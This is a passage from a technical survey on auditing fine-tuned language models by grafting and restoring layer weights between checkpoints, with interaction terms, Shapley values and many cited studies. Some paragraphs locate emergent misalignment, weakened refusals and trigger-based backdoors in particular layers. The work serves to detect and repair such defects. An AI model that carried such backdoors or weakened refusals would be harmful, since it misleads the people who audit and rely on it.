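| Output group | 50.0% | −8.82 | 0 of 120 |
| Scattered layers and output group (control) | 63.5% | −3.54 | 3 of 120 |
| Layers 21–30 | 75.0% | −5.46 | 8 of 120 |
| Layers 21–30 and output group | 74.0% | −5.13 | 11 of 120 |
| Layers 31–41 | 36.5% | −3.18 | 2 of 120 |
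| Layers 31–41 and output group | 34.4% | −3.21 | 1 of 120 |

Layers 21–30 with the output group improved direction by 23 points over the base model, but a control using scattered layers produced more than half of that gain. The remaining advantage, 74.0% against 63.5% and 11 tasks against three, is some evidence that layers 21–30 and the output group carry part of the skill. This evidence comes only from the discovery cases, because the researchers did not complete the confirmation run. Gemma's pass rule was also looser than Llama's. Gemma's best graft had worse calibration than the control, so it would have failed the test that Llama's joint graft failed.

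The study also copied internal values between the checkpoints. In Llama, copying the values at the feedback message's positions from the Instruct model into the base model raised correct direction by 20.8 to 29.2 points but made calibration worse. None of these interventions passed its test in any of the three checkpoint pairs.

### Why a damaging restoration does not locate a skill

Restoration removes whatever training added to a group of layers, but it also creates a combination of weights that never occurred in training. Qwen's layers 0–8 supply the input for 27 later layers. Post-training adjusted all 36 together, so the later layers may depend on small changes in how the early ones encode the text. If they do, restoring base weights in the early layers shifts that encoding and makes the later layers' output worse. The revision task then fails even if the skill depends mainly on the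 later layers.

The matched control reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, since some layers are more fragile than others. Beating a control made of scattered layers shows that the chosen group is unusually sensitive, which could be because it holds the skill or because much of the network depends on it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* similarly warns that replacing weights in Gemma causes broad disruption, which limits any conclusion about anatomy.

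Gemma also shows how a single success rate can hide different kinds of damage. Restoring layers 21–30 lowered success by 29.8 points and made the model get stuck more often, with the share of cases in which it repeated an earlier draft rising by 23.1 points. Restoring layers 31–41 lowered success by a similar amount, from 32.5% to 9.6%, but repetition fell by 38.5 points. This hybrid kept changing its drafts and ended much further from the target. An auditor should therefore record several behaviors and include tasks that the fine-tuning had no reason to affect. If the hybrid fails those as well, the restoration has probably caused general damage.

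The opposite mistake is to conclude that a group of layers didn't contribute to a behavioral change because restoring it has little effect. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Grafting UltraMedical's layers 13–18 into the Instruct parent raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two-thirds of the gap between the two models. Restoring the same layers in UltraMedical to their Instruct weights left its accuracy essentially unchanged, at 73.0% before and 73.8% after.

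The change in layers 13–18 was therefore enough to produce much of the improvement but not necessary for it, probably because changes in other layers can substitute for it. The supplementary word-count study used restoration results to choose which groups to graft. This saves compute, but doing the same here would have excluded layers 13–18.

### Comparing a span with equal spans elsewhere

In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion weights, each set consisting of a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model. In each set, they selected one span of neighboring layers, covering 15–35% of the network, where the pattern of similarity between internal values differed most between the base and reasoning models. They copied that span from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned model and compared the result with grafts of the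 same width at other positions. These control grafts were also contiguous, which avoided the extra boundaries that scattered layers would create.

The selected spans raised average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on 87 mathematics problems from MATH-500, 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 5.1 points on AIME 2025. Spans that didn't overlap the selected one lowered accuracy on average. In all 18 combinations of model and test, the selected span did better than the mean of the other positions, although many of the individual confidence intervals included zero. On the 413 MATH-500 problems not used to select the span, accuracy rose in five of the six models, by 0.7 to 3.6 points.

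The grafts may have helped only by making the models write longer answers. Lee and colleagues tested this by forcing ungrafted models to continue whenever they stopped early. The longer answers matched or beat the graft in some cases but did not consistently reproduce its gains.

The results support the claim that part of the reasoning change is located in specific layers. But in most of these sets the instruction-tuned and reasoning models are siblings, like the Qwen3-4B pair, so a gain could again come partly from removing instruction tuning. The medical pair doesn't have this problem, because UltraMedical descends directly from the model that received the graft.

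Average accuracy can also hide damage. Across the six sets, the selected spans preserved 91.9% of the answers that the host model got right, compared with 82.2% for spans elsewhere. When Lee and colleagues grafted layers 10–17 of a reasoning model into UltraMedical, medical accuracy did not change, because 134 questions went from wrong to right and 134 from right to wrong. Comparing individual answers before and after grafting takes little work and would reveal such changes.

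The position of a control also matters. In the same medical host, grafts into the early layers reduced accuracy in both mathematics and medicine, and a graft into the final eight layers sharply reduced medical accuracy and often caused repetitive text. Any candidate in the middle layers would look good compared with controls like these. Several controls at different depths, ideally including some close to the candidate, give a fairer comparison.

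Grafting layers from intermediate checkpoints can also show when a change becomes transferable. Lee and colleagues grafted layers 8–14 from each of eight checkpoints of a reasoning fine-tune of OLMo 3 7B into the original base model. On the 87 problems, the gain was 0.4 points with weights from step 1,000, 11.5 at step 12,000 and 14.6 at step 20,000. It then fell to 6.9 and 8.0 for the last two checkpoints, even though the complete model's AIME accuracy had continued to rise after step 12,000. The layers may have adapted further to the rest of the fine-tuned network and so fitted the base model less well. Gains in individual runs ranged from −4.6 to 24.1 points, so a larger test is needed to confirm the late fall.

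### Removing LoRA updates layer by layer

Restoration is especially easy in a LoRA model, because the additions leave the original weights unchanged. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the procedure for a model with LoRA additions on every attention and MLP matrix. The auditor sets B to zero in the chosen range of layers, which makes the product B · A zero, runs the test, and puts the saved values of B back before testing the next range. If the earlier checkpoint has its own LoRA addition, setting B to zero returns the layer to the original model from before either round of training, so the auditor should load the earlier checkpoint's A and B instead.

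Setting a layer's update to zero restores its base weights, whereas setting its output to zero, a common operation in interpretability research, disables the layer. For this reason, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, return attention weights to their base values. Their results then reflect the value of fine-tuning a component, without the damage caused by removing it.

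One study tested heads, single layers and windows of six layers in RankLLaMA, a 32-layer model fine-tuned to rank search results. Its "omit" test restores one part of the model by removing the attention update there and keeping the rest. Its "keep" test retains the attention update only in that part. Ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.199 for the base model and 0.911 for the fine-tuned one. Omitting the update from layers 13–18 caused the largest drop. Keeping it only in a six-layer window within layers 10–18 raised quality by more than 0.4 over the base model, which is over half of the full gain.

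However, the "keep" test doesn't isolate the effect of grafting the attention window. Every hybrid also kept the LoRA updates to all the MLPs, so some of the gain of 0.4 may come from those updates instead. Perlman and colleagues also found that keeping almost any single attention layer gave a similar improvement, with larger ones at layers 14 and 29, which would make sense if the MLPs supplied much of it. The right baseline is a hybrid with all the MLP updates and no attention updates. The omit tests don't have this problem, and they point to the same middle region.

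In a forum comment on emergent misalignment, researchers who had fine-tuned a 48-layer model with LoRA on every layer reported that removing the updates from the first 12 and last 12 layers reduced misalignment by only about 25%. The resulting model can be described as the fine-tuned model with its outer layers restored, or as the base model with the fine-tuned middle 24 layers grafted in, and it kept about three-quarters of the misalignment. Consistent with this, the same researchers found that LoRA updates trained on one layer at a time were most effective in the central layers. The comment doesn't give the number of prompts, the uncertainty or the result of removing the middle 24 layers' updates instead, so the figure is best treated as a lead to follow up.

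A graft's effect is easier to interpret as a share of what the full training run achieved. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) does this for models trained to ignore misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. It selects questions that the original model answers correctly without the hint and wrongly with it. It then copies the trained attention matrices into one group of layers of the original model and calculates

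share reproduced = (1 − h_hybrid) / (1 − h_trained)

where h is the fraction of these questions on which a model follows the hint. If the trained model follows it 20% of the time and the hybrid 40%, the graft has reproduced 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the improvement. The hybrid may have fixed different questions from the trained model, so the paper also counts the overlap question by question. Shares for separate groups can add up to more than 100%, because two groups can each reproduce most of the improvement.

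The size of the weight change is an unreliable guide for whole layers too. *Frames2LoRA* (2026), on a model that processes video, found that some early layers had relatively large LoRA updates but little effect when removed, while several later layers mattered more. When Lee and colleagues placed their grafts at the layers whose weights had changed most, average accuracy was lower than with the selected spans in all 18 comparisons.

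Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that weights changed most in the final layers. However, training only the middle layers gave better results, scoring 37.5% on grade-school mathematics compared with 28% for LoRA on every layer. Because this method requires a new training run, it can identify layers that learn the task well, but not which layers an existing run relied on.

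### Swapping one type of weight matrix

An auditor can also swap one type of matrix in every layer, such as the attention output matrix, rather than whole layers. Shao and Wu (2025) did this in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. They grafted one type of matrix at a time into the base model and tested the hybrids on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

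| Weights grafted | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.7% | 2,421 |
| Attention output | 20.0% | 5,418 |
| Attention query, key and value | 0.0% | 2,058 |
| MLP | 0.0% | 15,532 |
| All (reasoning model) | 23.3% | 11,892 |

Shao and Wu conclude that the attention output matrices are mainly responsible for reasoning. The evidence is thin. The improvement from 6.7% to 20.0% on a 30-problem test means that the model solved six problems instead of two. In models with 7 billion or more weights, the same graft still lengthened the answers but no longer brought a notable gain. They attribute this to mismatched normalization weights, but grafting those too did not restore the effect.

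Like restorations that damage the model, the failed MLP graft is hard to interpret. The hybrid repeated phrases endlessly, so it could not have shown any reasoning ability, even if the MLP changes carried some.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by removing updates. They trained a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It recovered 73–90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning tests. Removing all the attention updates reduced performance but left the model better than before training. Removing all the MLP updates did much more harm and, on one test, left the model worse than before training.

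Ward and colleagues also removed the updates one layer at a time. The model's next-token probabilities changed most when they did this to layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 of the 64. This measure counts every change in the output equally, whether or not it concerns reasoning, so it can rank layers for further tests but can't establish their role in reasoning.

The two studies differ in model size, training method and the direction of the test, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The attention output changes may be enough for a small gain in one 1.5-billion-weight model, while the MLP changes are needed for most of the gain in a 32-billion-weight one. Shao and Wu also trained the larger model with everything frozen except the attention output matrices, the embeddings, the final output matrix and the normalization weights. This matched full training on AIME 2024, at 36.7%, but scored 52.0%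 against 59.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The attention output matrices can evidently learn much of the skill when most of the network is frozen, but the skill may still end up elsewhere when all the weights are trained.

### Merging with a map of the layers

Some merging methods assume that certain layers do certain things, so their success is indirect evidence of where behaviors are located. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in languages with little mathematical training data. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics in English, and other copies on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. The changes from language training were mostly in the attention weights of the first and last few layers, while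 those from mathematics training were mostly in the second half of the network.

They checked part of this map by restoration. Returning the first five and last two of the 32 layers to their original weights left the mathematics gains intact. Selecting weights by the size of their change worked much less well, because the model needed more than 70–80% of the updates to keep its full improvement. With the outer layers free, Bandarkar and colleagues filled them from the language model and kept the middle from the mathematics model. The average scores on translated grade-school problems were as follows:

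| Language | Original model | Language model | Mathematics model | Average of both models' weights | Layer swap, default settings | Layer swap, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

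Swapping layers clearly helped in Swahili and Telugu. In Bengali it beat the mathematics model only with the best settings, and in Japanese it never did. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that their Japanese training was weak, and note that the original model was already fairly good in that language. The results fit their map for two languages, but many nearby settings worked about equally well, so the boundaries between the regions are imprecise. Inserting the same number of language-trained layers in the middle would test the map more directly.

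The hybrids also seemed to tolerate abrupt boundaries between one model's layers and the other's. The method includes optional buffer layers that average the two models' weights at these boundaries, but they gave no statistically significant benefit. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute this to the short training runs and expect the buffers to matter when the models' weights differ more. An auditor comparing checkpoints from a long run is therefore likely to see more damage at the boundaries than they did.

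Other methods use selected layers to repair safety. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless material can weaken its refusals, and Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, try to undo this without losing the new skill. For each layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's to get V, which stands for the effect of safety training. They then compare the fine-tuning update U with its projection by V:

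ρ = cos(U, C · U), where C = V · Vᵀ / ‖V‖

cos measures how closely two updates point in the same direction, and ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. If ρ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method treats the layer as unsafe and replaces U with a weighted average of U and the update from a separate model trained on safe answers.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on grade-school mathematics raised its rate of harmful answers on one test from 11.3% to 28.3%. *SafeMERGE* reduced the rate to 8.8%, with mathematical accuracy almost unchanged at 78.5%. When Djuhera and colleagues instead selected layers by how far their weights had moved, the harmful rate fell only to 17.4% and mathematical accuracy dropped to 42.1%. These results suggest that the direction of a weight change is a better basis for choosing layers than its size.

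This makes *SafeMERGE* a promising repair method, but the layers it selects are not necessarily the ones where fine-tuning weakened the refusals. The merged layers contain new safety training from another model, and the rate of harmful answers fell below the original chat model's. That training could be suppressing harmful answers caused by changes in other layers. To test whether the selected layers caused the problem, an auditor would restore them to the original chat model's weights, without new safety training, and compare the result with that of restoring an equal number of other layers.

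## When the effect of one group of layers depends on another

Restoring and grafting the same layers often give different results, as they did in Qwen3 8B and the medical fine-tune UltraMedical. Both results can be correct, because the two methods test the same weight change with different weights in the other layers. Four models (the two checkpoints and two hybrids) are enough to measure how much the effect of the change depends on those layers.

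### Four models and one identity

Split the network into an early group and a late group of layers. Write Y(e, l) for the behavioral score of the model with dose e in the early group and dose l in the late group. Y(0, 0) is then the score of the base checkpoint and Y(1, 1) that of the fine-tuned one. Grafting the late group into the base checkpoint changes the score by

Δ_B = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

and restoring the late group in the fine-tuned checkpoint loses

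Δ_D = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

Both are effects of the same late weight change. Δ_B is its effect after base early layers, and Δ_D its effect after fine-tuned ones (D stands for "descendant"). They differ by exactly the interaction:

C = Δ_D − Δ_B = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

The expression on the right treats the two groups alike, so the early group's restoration loss also exceeds its graft effect by C. Rearranging it gives the total effect of training:

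Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] + C

The total change is the early graft effect plus the late graft effect plus C. If C is zero, each group's share of the change is fixed. Otherwise, it depends on the order in which the auditor changes the groups. Suppose training raises the rate of bad advice from 0% to 50%, while the early graft alone raises it to 10% and the late graft alone raises it to 15%. C is then 25 points. The late group accounts for 15 of the 50 points (30%) if the auditor changes it first, and 40 of them (80%) if second. Both percentages are correct, so the claim that "the late layers cause 30% of the behavior" is incomplete without the order.

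C is positive when the late change has more effect after the fine-tuned early layers, and negative when the two changes partly replace each other. In UltraMedical, grafting layers 13–18 added 6.4 points and restoring them added 0.8, so C between those layers and the rest of the network is −0.8 − 6.4 = −7.2 points.

Statisticians use the same four-term difference to study how a treatment works through an intermediate cause, as *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* explains in its account of VanderWeele's method. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies it to activation patching and proves that the effects of inserting a component's values and removing them differ by exactly the interaction. In one example, an attention head in GPT-2 small helps the model complete a sentence with the right name. Inserting the head's normal values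 into a run on an altered prompt raised the logit margin by 2.575, while removing them from a normal run lowered it by only 0.294. The head ranks first of 144 heads by insertion and twelfth by removal.

C also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the logit margins are −4 for the base checkpoint, −2 for each hybrid and 0 for the fine-tuned checkpoint. The effects on the margin add up, so C is zero. If only two next tokens are plausible, the corresponding probabilities are 1.8%, 11.9%, 11.9% and 50%, which gives a C of 28 percentage points. An interaction in the rate of bad answers can therefore appear even when the layers' effects on the margin are additive, so it makes sense to calculate C for the margin as well.

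### Why a boundary patch is a weight hybrid

Copying an attention head's output between checkpoints is not the same as copying its weights. At a boundary between whole layers, however, the two operations coincide. The late layers receive nothing from the early ones except the residual stream. If Early_A denotes checkpoint A's layers up to the boundary and Late_B checkpoint B's layers after it, copying A's stream into B at every token position produces

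output = Late_B(Early_A(text))

This is the same computation as running a model with A's weights up to the boundary and B's weights after it. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) state this equivalence in *Representational Inertia* for their patching method, which also replaces the stream at every newly generated token.

Copying the stream is equivalent to grafting the layers only if the auditor groups the token embeddings with the early layers and assigns the final normalization and output matrix to one checkpoint. B must also compute its attention keys and values from the copied stream instead of reusing stored ones. The auditor must copy the stream at every position, because otherwise B's late layers also use B's own early computation at the positions that were not copied. For a graft of a middle span, the auditor copies the stream twice, from the host to the donor and back.

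This makes boundary patches usable as evidence about weights, but neither direction is sufficient alone. Suppose a fine-tuned model reverts to its old behavior when it receives the base model's stream at layer 15. Sharma and Trivedi point out that the responsible change could lie in the first 15 layers, or the later layers could be unable to overcome the base model's input. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor has to check whether the fine-tuned early layers install the behavior in the base model. In Sharma and Trivedi's tests, some behaviors switched at similar depths in both directions, while others needed many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

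### Late layers after base and instruct input

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured all four combinations in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion weights. For each of 600 prompts, both checkpoints generated the most likely next token, one step at a time, until their tokens first differed. Y is the logit of the instruct model's token at that position minus the logit of the base model's token.

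The late group starts at about 60% of the network's depth, a boundary that Zhou fixed before the combined analysis. All four models share the instruct model's final normalization and output matrix, so those weights are not part of the change under test. Averaged over the five pairs, the results were:

| Quantity | Logits |
|---|---|
| Late effect after base early layers (Δ_B) | +0.759 |
| Late effect after instruct early layers (Δ_D) | +2.439 |
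| Interaction (C) | +1.680 |

An auditor who only grafted the late layers would find less than a third of the effect found by one who only restored them. C was positive in every pair, from +1.253 in Llama 3.1 8B to +2.534 in Mistral 7B.

Swapping the late layers changed the most likely token almost as often with base input (48.6% of cases) as with instruct input (52.9%). But the swap made the instruct model's token the most likely one in only 22.3% of cases with base input, compared with 51.3% with instruct input.

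Zhou also tested whether these tokens matter for whole answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, the experiment took a point where a fine-tuned model and the base model chose different tokens, forced one of the two tokens, and let the ordinary fine-tuned model finish the answer. The two fine-tuned models tested were correct 3.2 and 2.5 percentage points more often when they continued from their own token than from the base model's. Since the hybrids didn't write the rest of the answers, this doesn't show how well they would write.

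A companion paper, Zhou's *The Convergence Gap* (2026), finds a similar asymmetry with a different measure. It decodes a next-token prediction from every layer and measures how far each is from the final prediction. Instruction-tuned models reach their final prediction in later layers. Grafting their late MLPs into base models increased the distance in the last fifth of the network by 0.34 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions), and restoring the late MLPs reduced it by 0.51. Grafting the middle MLPs changed the distance by −0.05, slightly in the wrong direction, but restoring them reduced it by 0.23. An auditor relying on grafts would therefore have dismissed the middle MLPs. Given these results, Zhou does not describe the late MLPs as a self-contained module. A follow-up with different layer windows found a late graft effect of only 0.070, with an interval that included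 zero.

### Seven descendants of one base model

Late layers can have a large effect without interacting strongly with early layers. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.430 logits when they received input from the base model's early layers and by 3.275 when they received it from OpenMath2's own. The interaction C was therefore −0.154, with an interval that included zero. The late layers raised the margin about as much whether or not the early layers had been fine-tuned on mathematics.

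On a broader set of 1,400 prompts, with the boundary at layer 19 of 32, Zhou found a wide range of interactions among seven descendants of the same base model:

| Descendant of Llama 3.1 8B | C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.391 |
| Meta's Instruct version | +1.570 |
| Hermes 3 | +1.646 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.732 |
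| Tulu, final version | +2.202 |

Because the descendants share a base model, differences in architecture or neuron order can't be the explanation. But the descendants differ in data, method and amount of training, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training is responsible. Each also disagrees with the base model at different tokens, so the rows measure different sets of decisions. The three Tulu rows come from successive checkpoints of one model and suggest that the dependence grew during its training.

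Further training alone does not produce a large C. Zhou trained two more copies of the base model, one on code and one on biomedical text. Both got better at predicting text from their subject, by 4.66% and 4.81%, but their interactions on the broad prompt set were only −0.002 and +0.018. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction was +0.283. A general prompt set can miss an interaction, so an auditor should measure C on prompts that bring out the behavior in question.

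### The same answers with familiar or invented cues

To isolate one difference in training, Zhou fine-tuned pairs of models on the same problems and answers, with the same LoRA settings and number of updates. Each answer appeared in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed. The difference was how the format was requested. One training set used ordinary instructions, and the other used arbitrary codes such as "::DAX::", whose meanings the model had to learn. All the models learned the task, with at least 99.8% of held-out answers in the requested format.

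| Base model | Training run | C, familiar instruction | C, invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | +0.825 | +3.877 | +3.053 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | +0.370 | +9.874 | +9.504 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | +1.577 | +5.712 | +4.134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | −4.547 | −2.453 | +2.094 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | −6.220 | −2.499 | +3.721 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | −3.817 | +2.910 | +6.727 |

The invented codes raised C in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen (95% interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 in Llama (2.11 to 6.70). Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already represent a request for JSON in ordinary words, so a change in the late layers can use it. The early layers have no representation of what "::DAX::" means, so training has to change them too.

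The size of C is much less consistent than the direction of the shift. Llama's interaction stayed negative in two of the three runs with invented codes, so its late change still had more effect after base input than after its own. In Zhou's first analysis, the rival token for each answer depended on the prompt and matched in only two of 468 paired cases, so Zhou corrected the comparison to use a shared rival. Using only the correct token's logit, the average shift was still 4.13 in Llama but 2.15 in Qwen, where the interval reached down to 0.06.

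Backdoors also attach a response to an arbitrary trigger, so the experiment's result may apply to them. If it does, grafting only the late layers would understate those layers' role in a backdoor more than their role in a behavior that ordinary words evoke. A failed late graft doesn't show that the late layers play no part in the backdoor.

### Checks on the interaction

Mixing layers could produce a false interaction if fine-tuning had only rotated the residual stream, because the fine-tuned model's late layers would not correctly process the base model's activations. Zhou fitted the rotation that best aligned the two checkpoints' streams on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The interaction changed only from +1.609 to +1.615. Copying a model's own stream back into itself reproduced its normal logits exactly, which rules out a fault in the patching code. Replacing the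 instruct model's output matrix with the base model's changed the interaction from +1.680 to +1.704.

The interaction was positive for all five pairs at every boundary, but its size depended on where the boundary was placed. It was largest at half depth (+1.795), fell to +1.146 at 80% depth, and was +0.340 when the late group contained only the last layer.

The choice of token matters more. At random later disagreements, the interaction was only 56% as large as at the first one, so the headline figure is not typical of all tokens in an answer. The interaction was also present, at about +1.5 logits, when each model had written its own preceding text. For short prepared continuations in four Llama descendants, it was still +2.71 after eight tokens. Because these tests scored text that the researcher supplied, they do not show how often a hybrid would exhibit the behavior in answers it wrote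 freely, which is what most auditors need to know.

### Changed inputs in partly merged networks

Layers interact because each one is trained to work with the output of the layers before it. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), a paper on compression, notes that later layers may amplify, suppress or compensate for an error from an earlier layer.

Merging earlier layers changes the inputs that later layers receive. Buzzega, Salami and colleagues measured this shift while merging eight image classifiers into one (*Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, 2025). For each layer, they compared the inputs in its original network with those it received after the earlier layers had been merged, using a distance based on the inputs' mean and covariance. The distance grew sharply with depth and was larger in the bigger of two models. Many merging methods calculate how to combine a layer from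 the original inputs, which differ from those it receives in the merged model. Buzzega and colleagues merge one layer at a time and recompute the inputs before moving to the next. In an ablation with LoRA models, this raised accuracy relative to the individual models from 74.3% to 85.8% on the smaller image model, and from 97.5% to 99.8% on Llama 3 8B.

An auditor can use the measurement but should avoid the repair, because recomputing the inputs leads to new late weights that belong to neither checkpoint. The result then no longer tests the original weight difference.

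The shift can also make C positive when the two groups do not work together. Suppose the four scores would be 0, 1, 2 and 3 if the effects added up, but mismatched layers lower each hybrid's score by one point. The scores become 0, 0, 1 and 3, and C rises from 0 to 2. Zhou's alignment test addresses one kind of mismatch, and OpenMath2 shows that base input does not always impair fine-tuned late layers. For a new pair of checkpoints, the auditor should still test both hybrids on unrelated tasks before interpreting C as a division of labor.

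Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, shows that within a single pass through the network, the interaction runs only forward: an early edit changes what a late layer receives, and a late edit cannot change what an early layer computes. (Over a long answer it can, because each new token becomes part of the input.) Khemais deletes parts of layers instead of swapping them between checkpoints, but the same calculus applies to any score that varies smoothly with the two doses:

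C = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²Y/∂e∂l de dl

The integrand is the rate at which the late dose's effect changes as the early dose rises. If Y = 2e + 3l + 4el, for example, C is 4. With both doses at one half, the first two terms contribute 2.5, half their full value, and the interaction contributes 1, a quarter of its full value. Interactions therefore tend to matter less between checkpoints that are close together. Khemais found no simple rule that predicts the sign of C from the two separate effects, so an auditor has to run the fourth model.

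### Redundancy and synergy among several groups

With n groups, switching each one fully on or off gives 2ⁿ models, or 16 for four groups and 256 for eight. The interaction between groups i and j, with all others at base weights, is

I(i, j) = Y(i and j) − Y(i) − Y(j) + Y(neither)

The total effect of training is the sum of the single graft effects, the pair interactions, and further terms for sets of three or more groups. For eight groups, measuring the base checkpoint, the single grafts and the pairs takes 37 models. Subtracting the single effects and pair interactions from the known total gives the sum of the higher terms. A small remainder suggests that these terms are small, but it can also occur when large positive and negative terms cancel.

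Groups are redundant when any one of them can be reverted with little loss because another produces the same effect. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, found a clear case in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning its last six image layers raised accuracy on synthetic financial charts from 13.6% to 98.5%. Restoring the original attention value and output weights left accuracy unchanged, yet grafting only the fine-tuned versions of those weights into the original model recovered 81% of the gain. Restoring the MLPs lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and grafting them recovered 99% of the gain. The two recovered shares add up to 180%, so they can't be separate contributions to the improvement.

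Liao and colleagues expected that if restoring the attention weights lowered accuracy only slightly, those weights would recover at most a quarter of the gain. They recovered more than that in all five of the study's settings. The redundancy was only partial on a harder test, recognizing aircraft models, where restoring the attention weights lowered accuracy by 6.1 points and restoring the MLPs lowered it by 12.7. Restoring the attention weights also reduced the margin of the correct answer in every setting, including the charts, so accuracy did not capture all of their contribution.

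Redundancy can arise even when effects on the margin nearly add up. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons per question in three small language models and tested all 4,096 subsets, replacing the neurons' values, not their weights. Replacing all 12 often switched the answer to a two-step question, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Where this worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer on 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Yet very few pairs of neurons interacted strongly. If the original margin is 3 and two subsets each reduce it by 4, either is enough to change the answer. Such alternatives were more common where the original margin was small, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small margin after seeing some of the results.

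Synergy is the opposite case, in which groups have little effect separately and a large one together. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example in which a drug activates a protein, and the two can attack the disease only in combination.

Interactions can even reverse a group's effect. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the attention heads outside a known 26-head circuit. This lowered the margin for the correct name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also disabled, so no single number describes what the outside heads contribute.

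### Averaging over every order

Shapley values, from game theory, divide the total by averaging over all the orders in which an auditor could add the groups. *TACTICL* (2026), which uses them to measure how much each layer contributes to the quality of a model for tabular data, gives the formula, here written for group i:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other groups, |S| is the number of groups in S, and v is the score when a given set of groups is changed. With two groups, the formula splits C equally between them. Zhou's late layers would receive (0.759 + 2.439) / 2, or about 1.60 logits.

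The following figures are invented. Three groups of layers produce these rates of bad medical advice when fine-tuned weights replace their base weights:

| Groups with fine-tuned weights | Bad answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Early | 0% |
| Middle | 20% |
| Late | 0% |
| Early and middle | 50% |
| Early and late | 0% |
| Middle and late | 30% |
| All three | 60% |

There are six possible orders. The early group adds nothing in the three orders where it comes before the middle group, and 30 points in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is 15. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

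| Group | Graft effect | Restoration loss | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Middle | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Late | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Sum | 20 | 100 | 60 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual change of 60 points. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) lists this among the properties that make the division fair, along with equal values for groups that contribute equally to every combination.

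The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of layers grows. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) counts 32 × 2³² evaluations (about 137 billion) for a 32-layer model. Storing each result and reusing it for every layer would reduce this to 2³², which is still over four billion. Auditors can instead sample random orders of the layers or combine the layers into a few groups. With eight groups, they need to evaluate only 256 models, which is feasible when the measure is a logit margin.

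Because a Shapley value is an average, it also doesn't show how the groups interact. If two groups each produce 60% bad answers alone and still 60% together, each has a Shapley value of 30. The values are the same if neither group produces any bad answers alone but they produce 60% together. To remove the behavior, a developer would have to restore both groups in the first case but only one, either one, in the second. An auditor should report the graft effects and restoration losses next to the Shapley values, because they differ between these cases.

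## Finding the individual weights, neurons and attention heads

Eight of the 28 layers in Llama 3.2 3B still contain 192 attention heads and about 65,500 neurons. Identifying the heads or neurons responsible for a behavioral change would tell an auditor much more than identifying the layers, but there are far too many combinations to test. Researchers have instead either let an optimizer choose which weights to graft or scored each head and neuron separately.

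### Learning which weights to graft

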